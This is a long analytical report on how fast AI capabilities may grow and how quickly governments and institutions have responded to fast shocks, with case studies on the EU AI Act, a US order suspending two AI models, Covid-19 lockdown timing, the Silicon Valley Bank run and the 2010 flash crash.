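The window formula assumes a constant doubling time, but doubling times could shrink if AI took over all AI research and each improvement in AI sped up the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that the quality of AI software would first double in 4.5 months in this scenario. They estimate from past research that each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so after about 17 months, progress would be ten times as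 fast as it is today.

With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, six doublings take 27 months. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, all six take 15 months, and the sixth takes only about five weeks. A planner who measured the doubling time on the day of the warning and assumed it would stay constant would overestimate the time left to respond by a year.

The 76% figure is very uncertain. Progress accelerates only if improvements in AI add to research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use estimates from three areas of AI research, and in two of them the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow down. The calculation also leaves out practical limits such as training time. By the ninth doubling, software would be doubling in quality about every two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might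 get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

AI has not fully automated research and development. Chan and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

### Growth may level off

Exponential growth eventually stops, and if it stops below the harmful level, the harm never comes. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that AI's growth was fastest on 6 June 2025. The paper suggests that growth looked exponential because one technology took over as another levelled off. Progress came first from larger models, then from models trained to reason step by step. If so, fast growth will last only as long as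 new breakthroughs keep coming.

Ge and colleagues present their S-shaped curve as a plausible alternative and accept that the data alone cannot settle the question. Later results count against their curve. It rises fastest around June 2025, when it is halfway to its ceiling, and METR's figures for models released around then would put that ceiling at tasks of roughly four hours. METR estimated 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, although the range was 1.8 to 21 hours. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

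AI's growth could still level off, but it is very hard to predict when. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Similarly, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives.

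A ceiling above the harmful level may not add much time to respond. If the ceiling is twice the harmful level, growth along an S-shaped curve from S to H takes about seven times the initial doubling time, instead of six. With a four-month doubling time, the window is about 28 months, which is still too short for a 36-month response. If the ceiling is only 10% above the harmful level, the window is about 38 months, which is just long enough.

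### Early warnings may be ambiguous

To use the formula, planners must also know the doubling time. METR's data give a doubling time of 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on whether the calculation starts in 2019, 2023 or 2024. Six doublings would then take about 39, 26 or 18 months, and only the first is long enough for a 36-month response. The estimate also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR revised them in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

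Measurements of individual models are rough too. Even with the new tasks, the top of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 131 days, it would take about five months to grow by that much.

Equal increases on METR's time-horizon scale do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. But the trend doesn't show which tasks would make AI dangerous to a particular institution, so a planner would still have to work that out.

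A small disaster could end the debate and prompt protective rules, as some forecasters expect. But in the 36-month example, even a disaster that made everyone recognise the problem and agree on a response immediately would save only 12 months, because the response would still take two years to implement and take effect.

A government can implement a policy much faster if it already has the powers it needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government issued an export-control directive in June 2026 suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market.

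### Could AI speed up institutions too?

AI could also help institutions respond faster by searching hospital records or benefit claims for early signs of trouble and by helping officials compare possible responses. Chan and colleagues recommend bringing AI into government policy work, but they have no measurements of how much time this would save.

Suppose AI made recognition and decision ten times faster. In the example, those two steps would take just over one month instead of 12, and the whole response would take about 25 months instead of 36, which is still slightly too long for a 24-month window. The government would also have to speed up implementation or effect, which depend more on builders, employers and the public.

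*The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* finds that advances in information processing had not substantially shortened the last of these lags by 2001. Today's AI is far more capable than the computers of that period, but households and companies still take time to change their spending.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but they think human thought and official schedules will still limit how quickly people can make good decisions. Their example is from the pandemic, when the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the final trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better analysis wouldn't have shortened that notice period.

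AI may also help attackers more than defenders, depending on the threat. Chan and colleagues suggest that attack and defence could speed up together in computer security, because both consist largely of software. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

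AI can add to an institution's workload as well as its capacity. In the queueing example, if AI doubled the office's capacity from 10 cases a year to 20, and arrivals also doubled from 9 to 18, the average case would take six months instead of a year. If arrivals instead tripled to 27, the office would fall further behind every year.

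## How quickly do institutions act?

A 36-month response would be fast for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 58 significant standards that OSHA had issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average to finish, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

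The auditors attributed the delays partly to procedures that Congress, presidents and the courts had added over time. For example, OSHA must show that affected industries can afford a new standard and have the technology to meet it. Changing priorities inside the agency also delayed some standards.

Other government actions have taken anywhere from hours to years. The times in the table run from a formal proposal, except in the last row, where they run from the first reported phone call to officials. They leave out most of the time people took to recognise the problem.

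| Action | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Postponement of part of the EU AI Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Main US pandemic relief law | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 days |
| US directive on two Anthropic models | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | about a day |

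### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal mostly regulated AI according to its intended use, an approach that is hard to apply to chatbots because they have many uses, from writing birthday poems to ranking job applicants. The EU then "scrambled" to adapt the draft to such models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of AI laws by the think tank CSIS. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

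Most of the duties began later still. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the first bans starting in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, with enforcement of both from August 2026. That same month, companies were also due to start following the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

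But the technical standards that explain how to comply were not ready. The EU postponed these rules to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys to August 2028, a year later than planned. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the missing standards and support.

The postponement took only eight months to pass. According to the law firm Cooley, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original rules would have applied. The approaching deadline helped speed its passage, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes this part of the package as having "utmost priority". Legislators also used the opportunity to ban AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people, starting in December 2026.

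### Congress and the White House

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI (the most capable models), according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

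The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it becomes law. If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow about 18-fold in 18 months. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

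Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One obstacle to progress was President Trump's opposition to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The White House moved faster, mostly through voluntary arrangements. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that its attitude changed after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Six companies signed an accord on safety practices in September (Hiscott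 and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Voluntary commitments can start within weeks because no legislature has to pass them. However, a company can abandon them just as quickly, and they don't bind a company that never signed.

### Emergency legislation

Congress can also act very quickly. In March 2020 it passed three laws in response to Covid-19. The largest provided about $2.2 trillion. It passed the Senate 96 to 0, and President Trump signed it eight days after Senate leaders introduced their bill. Three years later, regulators took a weekend to guarantee the deposits of a failed California bank.

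Carrying out the relief law took longer than passing it, and the delay depended heavily on which records and systems were already in place. The tax authority had many people's bank details from their tax returns, so it made the first direct payments about two weeks after the law passed. The law also created unemployment benefits for the self-employed, but state benefit offices had no earnings records for many of them and often used decades-old software. Many applicants waited well over a month.

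### The order against two AI models

The American government acted faster still on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

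Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, in a call about something else, and spoke to the Treasury secretary later that day. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm, without details of the government's security concern, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm.

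The government's response probably took longer than one day. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the release of Fable 5, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reports. If the response began with the announcement of Mythos in April, it took about two months.

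The government never published the order. It most likely acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

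Export law also treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone, including Americans.

The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and quicker reports of serious safeguard failures.

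The original danger may have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and officials could hardly have repeated the tests in a day. They had to choose between acting on a report of danger that might be exaggerated and leaving the model available while they checked.

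### Why policy stays still and then jumps

Governments often do little about a problem for years and then change course abruptly. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner measured this pattern in American federal budgets. They took the amounts Congress had authorised each year since 1947 in dozens of categories, such as energy or health research, and calculated the annual percentage change in each after correcting for inflation. They then combined all the changes in one chart.

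In most years a category's budget hardly changed, but occasionally it grew or shrank enormously. The chart has a much taller peak near zero, much longer tails and fewer moderate changes than the roughly bell-shaped curve we would expect if budgets responded smoothly to many independent pressures. In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues reported the same shape in the budgets of several other countries.

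Jones and Baumgartner attribute the pattern to friction. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, and a change has to get past committees, votes and possible vetoes, so they don't respond to small signs of trouble. The gap between policy and circumstances widens until a crisis or an election forces the subject onto the agenda, and then legislators correct years of neglect at once.

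In a simple model, the right budget for a programme rises or falls at random by $1 million each year. Without friction, legislators would change the actual budget by $1 million every year to match. With friction, they leave the budget alone until it is $3 million too high or too low, and then correct the whole gap. A random walk takes an average of 3², or nine, steps to get three steps from its starting point, so the budget stays the same in about eight years out of nine and changes by $3 million in the other.

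The average squared change is the same in both cases, but friction concentrates it in a few years. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of their average squared change. (The averages here are taken around zero because rises and falls are equally likely.) A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In the example, it is 1 without friction and

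(3⁴/9) / (3²/9)² = 9

with it.

Long tails alone do not prove that friction is the cause. Suppose changes in half the categories follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, and changes in the other half follow one with a standard deviation of 20%. Combining them gives a kurtosis of about 5.9, although no category has unusual jumps of its own. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen provided better evidence in 2003. They found that changes were more extreme in processes such as lawmaking and budgeting, where decisions required more effort and agreement, than in elections or financial markets.

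American AI policy in 2026 seems to fit the idea that officials can attend to only a few problems at once. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the previous administration's export rule for AI, calling it a burden on innovation. In June 2026 the same department blocked foreigners from using two models within hours. At that point, its export-control bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Officials may have had good reasons for the gap, but limited attention could also explain it.

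### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma about when to control a new technology. The technology is easy to control while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2026 the United Nations' scientific panel on AI restated the dilemma for governments deciding how to regulate AI.

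Collingridge used the car as his example. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from unsurfaced roads. The commission could do something about dust, but it could not have foreseen suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk. By the time planners understood that problem, millions of people already lived in those suburbs.

The EU faced both halves of the dilemma with AI. Its 2021 proposal came early but largely did not cover general-purpose models. If the Commission had waited until 2023, it could have written rules for chatbots from the start, but tens of millions of people were already using them by then.

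Governments can sometimes control a technology after it is in wide use. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Manufacturers had by then used ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans for decades. In 1987, governments signed a treaty to limit those chemicals. The treaty worked partly because industry could develop substitutes for them, so people could keep their refrigerators. A hospital that depends on an AI system may have no substitute for it.

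Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply, and watching closely for signs of error, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. For example, a hospital could keep some staff trained to work without its AI system, although it would have to pay for skills it seldom used.

### Institutions that AI is already overloading

Some smaller institutions have had to change their rules because AI makes text so easy to produce. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap and mentioned a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope".

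Submissions nevertheless reached 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the limit. But the limit doesn't restrict how many people submit, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions for its 2027 meeting. It also publishes the submissions with their authors' names and requires a video of an author explaining the work. The organisers' *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, compared with around 800 before. An author can produce a paper in an afternoon with AI, but reviewers still need time to decide whether it is worth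 publishing. The video at least lets them check quickly whether an author understands the paper.

Schools reacted within weeks to the first popular chatbot. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, about a month after its release, and reversed the decision that May. In September 2026, the city announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

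Both districts had to decide with little evidence. A Stanford review published that November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education could test cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that students generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A school that waited for better studies would let several more classes of pupils use AI in the meantime. A ban might make those pupils miss out on something useful, but a school can lift a ban more easily than it can make up two years of writing that a pupil missed.

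### What speed costs and what slowness protects

Officials make more mistakes in fast programmes because they have less time to check. According to the GAO, the American government sent about $1.4 billion in pandemic relief to dead people in the first weeks. The GAO later estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total. Some fraud was worth accepting so that honest applicants could pay their rent, but with better records the states could have stopped more of it without slowing payments.

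Fast decisions also get less scrutiny. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June directive and did not need to. An ordinary licence application can go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

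Emergency powers can last much longer than the emergency. After the main American export-control law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. Congress did not replace the law until 2018. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

Slow procedures let people who would suffer from a bad rule object before it applies to them. They can also make a rule more likely to survive in court. OSHA may issue a temporary standard without the usual consultation when workers face grave danger. Before the pandemic it had done this nine times. Opponents challenged six of those standards in court, and only one of the six survived intact. In November 2021 OSHA used the same power to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested for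 Covid-19, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later.

But slowness also harms people who have no part in the procedure. In 1997 OSHA announced plans for a stricter limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs of people who cut stone or concrete. It did not issue the standard until 2016. Employers who opposed the rule had those 19 years to make their case, while workers kept breathing the dust. OSHA estimated that the standard would save more than 600 lives a year once fully effective.

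How quickly officials should act depends partly on how easily they can undo a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a safe AI model costs $10 million a day and leaving a dangerous one available costs $100 million a day. If officials think there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, suspending it costs an average of $8 million a day (80% of $10 million) and waiting costs $20 million (20% of $100 million), so they should suspend it immediately. If tests then lower their estimate below about 9%, suspension costs more on average than waiting, and they should end it.

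The calculation justifies acting fast only if someone keeps reviewing the action and has the power to stop it. A legislature can require this by setting short expiry dates for emergency orders, having the reasons published as soon as it is safe, and letting a court review the orders quickly. An expiry date is a weak protection if renewal becomes routine, as it did with the emergency over Iran, so officials should have to present new evidence for each extension.

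## What happened in past shocks that unfolded within days or weeks?

European governments had a few weeks to respond to the coronavirus in early 2020. American regulators had about a day and a half when customers rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. In the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, officials had no time to decide anything, because prices collapsed and mostly recovered within half an hour.

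### Covid-19 in early 2020

Researchers have measured the speed of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the effect of delay, better than for any other recent shock, though technology did not cause it. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimates that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments restricted contact. A restriction then took at least nine days to affect the figures, because people usually fell ill about five days after infection and went to hospital several days after that. In nine days cases could double three times, an eightfold increase, before anyone could see whether the restriction was working.

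Early published estimates, mostly from China, had put the doubling time at five to seven days. A government that assumed a six-day doubling time would expect cases to grow 11-fold in three weeks, but if they doubled every three days, they would grow 128-fold. Public discussion also focused on the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Pellis and colleagues point out that this number contains no information about time. If each case infects 2.2 others, the epidemic might double every week or every three and a half days, depending on how soon people pass the virus on.

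The UK had warnings of Covid-19 well before its own cases surged. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and Italy closed off several towns a month later. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry, examined how the country's four governments responded. Its *Module 2 Report*, published in November 2025, calls that February "a lost month". By 13 March it was clear that the UK had several times more cases than officials had estimated, according to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

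Other countries were slow too. *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe* finds that European governments took an average of nine days after the early deaths to impose a lockdown, and that a typical epidemic grew about tenfold in that time.

Hallett found that existing public health law let British ministers act quickly, although Parliament had less chance to scrutinise the rules. But none of the UK's four governments had planned for a lockdown or worked out how to end one, and their system for tracing infected people's contacts was far too small. In the United States, many of the first test kits that federal scientists sent to state laboratories in February didn't work, so for weeks the official count missed most cases.

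Officials therefore had to improvise. Three days before the lockdown, the British government announced a scheme to pay the wages of idle workers. Communications staff in the prime minister's office wrote the slogan "Stay at Home" without asking the health service or behavioural scientists. People understood it and mostly complied, but some who needed a doctor also stayed at home.

A lack of information explains only part of the delay. By the autumn the four governments had more tests, better data and months of experience, and scientists had predicted a second wave. But Hallett found that most of them acted too late again.

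### The value of a week

In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibodies. They then changed the date of the first lockdown in the model.

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
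| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The lockdown's end date mattered less. Relaxing it two weeks sooner would have added an estimated 9,400 deaths by December, though the range around that estimate includes zero.

The inquiry's executive summary turned this into a claim that modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19* that the wording overstated the certainty of the result. The modelled scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but the inquiry still maintains that an earlier lockdown would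 have saved many thousands of lives.

A simpler model makes it easier to see where such figures come from. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimate that new cases in England grew by about 21% a day at first and by about 6% a day under voluntary distancing, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. If the same sequence begins a week earlier, it begins with fewer cases, by a factor of

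1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8.

Every later figure is then 74% smaller. The full simulation by Arnold and colleagues gives the same percentage reduction, equivalent to 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. They also estimate that the lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

The regulator's point about the voluntary measures matters because, with the growth rates that Arnold and colleagues estimate, moving only the lockdown a week earlier would reduce cases by roughly 40%, instead of 74%.

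Arnold and colleagues also cite an American model in which starting all measures a week earlier reduces reported deaths up to 3 May 2020 by 54%, or about 35,000. In the New York area the reduction is 86%. According to a Johns Hopkins review, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, the model treats all the measures as a single package, and its results apply mainly to large cities. When states lift restrictions in the model, cases keep falling for almost two weeks, which looks like success, and then surge. Waiting one more week before restoring the restrictions adds about 32,000 deaths by July.

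All these models assume that people would have responded to the same measures in the same way a week earlier. That is doubtful, because people were also reacting to the news, which was less frightening a week earlier. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full lockdown. If so, advice and fear had done much to reduce infections. Knock and colleagues found instead that only a lockdown consistently stopped the epidemic from growing. The question is hard to settle with British data because the voluntary and compulsory measures started only a week apart.

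Other objections are weaker. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two Oxford academics complained the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it was published in one in 2021. UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3%. That figure is the average effect of stricter policies compared with looser ones, not the effect of starting the same policies a week sooner while cases are doubling every three days.

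The estimates for England cover only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not claim an earlier lockdown would have reduced the pandemic's total UK death toll of 227,000. Knock and colleagues accept that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. But delaying infections still helped, because by their estimate the share of infected people who died fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave as hospitals improved their care, and the first vaccinations began in December.

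There is therefore good evidence that acting a week earlier would have saved many lives in the first wave, but the figure of 23,000 could be far off.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday. It expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed the bank that morning.

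| Bank | Withdrawals as a share of deposits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | about 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | about 9% | 10 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | about 25%, and a further 60% expected | 2 days |

Many people blamed smartphones and Twitter for the run. The finance researcher Anthony Cookson and colleagues found that banks with more Twitter discussion beforehand lost more of their stock market value during the run, even after accounting for their financial weaknesses. The effect was stronger at weaker banks. During the run, bursts of negative tweets about a bank preceded falls in its share price, sometimes by only minutes. However, these findings are about shareholders and don't measure how many depositors left because of tweets.

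Marco Cipriani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined payments between banks and found that 22 banks suffered runs in March 2023, with a small number of large depositors making most of the withdrawals. Large depositors at Continental Illinois were already moving money electronically in 1984. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had an unusual amount in common, since many had the same investors, who phoned and messaged them with the same advice.

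That advice made sense for each customer. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, and about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit. Suppose a company had $10 million there, and thought the bank had a 5% chance of failing and that failure would wipe out a tenth of uninsured deposits. Its expected loss from staying would be about $49,000, while moving the money took a few minutes.

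The bank's supervisors had more than a year of warning. Its published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire capital. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its own review that supervisors did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not do enough about the ones they found. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement and had not delivered it when the bank failed.

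CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself* describes supervisors as unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers and says they spent a long time collecting evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. This is a reasonable way to treat a bank that might be sound, but it was too slow for a run that lasted two days.

The Federal Reserve has a standing facility that lends to banks against bonds and other assets. Silicon Valley Bank could have borrowed much more from this facility if it had prepared, but it had pledged few assets in advance and had not taken out a test loan in 2022. On Thursday its staff tried to transfer more bonds to the Federal Reserve but couldn't finish in time.

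Over the weekend, the authorities guaranteed all deposits, including those above the insurance limit, under an exception that Congress had created in 1991 for failures that threaten the whole financial system. Using the exception required two-thirds votes at two agencies and the approval of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. The Federal Reserve also created a programme that lent to banks against the face value of their bonds, so that other banks would not have to sell theirs at a loss. Officials announced both measures on Sunday evening, and customers could reach their money on Monday.

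The rescue did not end the danger. First Republic, another Californian bank, lost more than $100 billion in deposits and failed on 1 May.

Nobody has modeled what earlier supervision of Silicon Valley Bank would have saved, as Knock and colleagues did for an earlier lockdown. Regulators at first estimated that the bank's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion. If supervisors had forced the bank to raise capital a year earlier, they might have prevented most of this loss, but they might also have alarmed its customers. According to VOA, the Federal Reserve thought stricter rules might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. It also expected that new rules could take years to implement.

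### The flash crash

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4 billion. The contracts track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A sale of this size would usually take about five hours, but the firm's program finished it in 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 leading companies was down nearly 990 points, or 9.1%.

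The firm had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but ended up owning only about 200 more.

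This created a feedback loop. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If trading firms then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, even though no more people want to own them. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), a member of the commission that regulates American futures, describes how traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

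Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. By 2:45, outstanding orders to buy the largest fund that follows the S&P 500 had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These were some warning signs, but traders are often nervous, and an official who noticed them had only minutes to work out why this day was different.

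At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers calculated that the next trades could push the price outside a permitted range, and automatically stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The price was then at its lowest of the day. Buyers returned, and it began to recover.

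The trading pause probably helped, but the recovery that followed does not by itself prove it, because some extreme falls reverse without a pause.

The stock exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole market, but it did not apply. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 pm even that would not have stopped trading. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but orders could still go to exchanges that had not slowed it. Many trading firms had their own safety limits and switched off their systems. This protected each firm but removed most of the remaining buyers, and some shares sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000.

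Exchanges had to improvise afterwards, and they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm. This returned shares to investors who had panicked and sold at 61% below the 2:40 pm price, but not to those who had sold at 59% below it.

Delay by officials did little harm in this case, because most prices had recovered by about 3 pm. Schapiro and Gensler (2010), in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, released the final official account in October, almost five months later. That account was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader working from home near London with placing huge fake orders that contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to related offences. The exchange's computers had paused trading without using any of this information.

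### How the new halts worked

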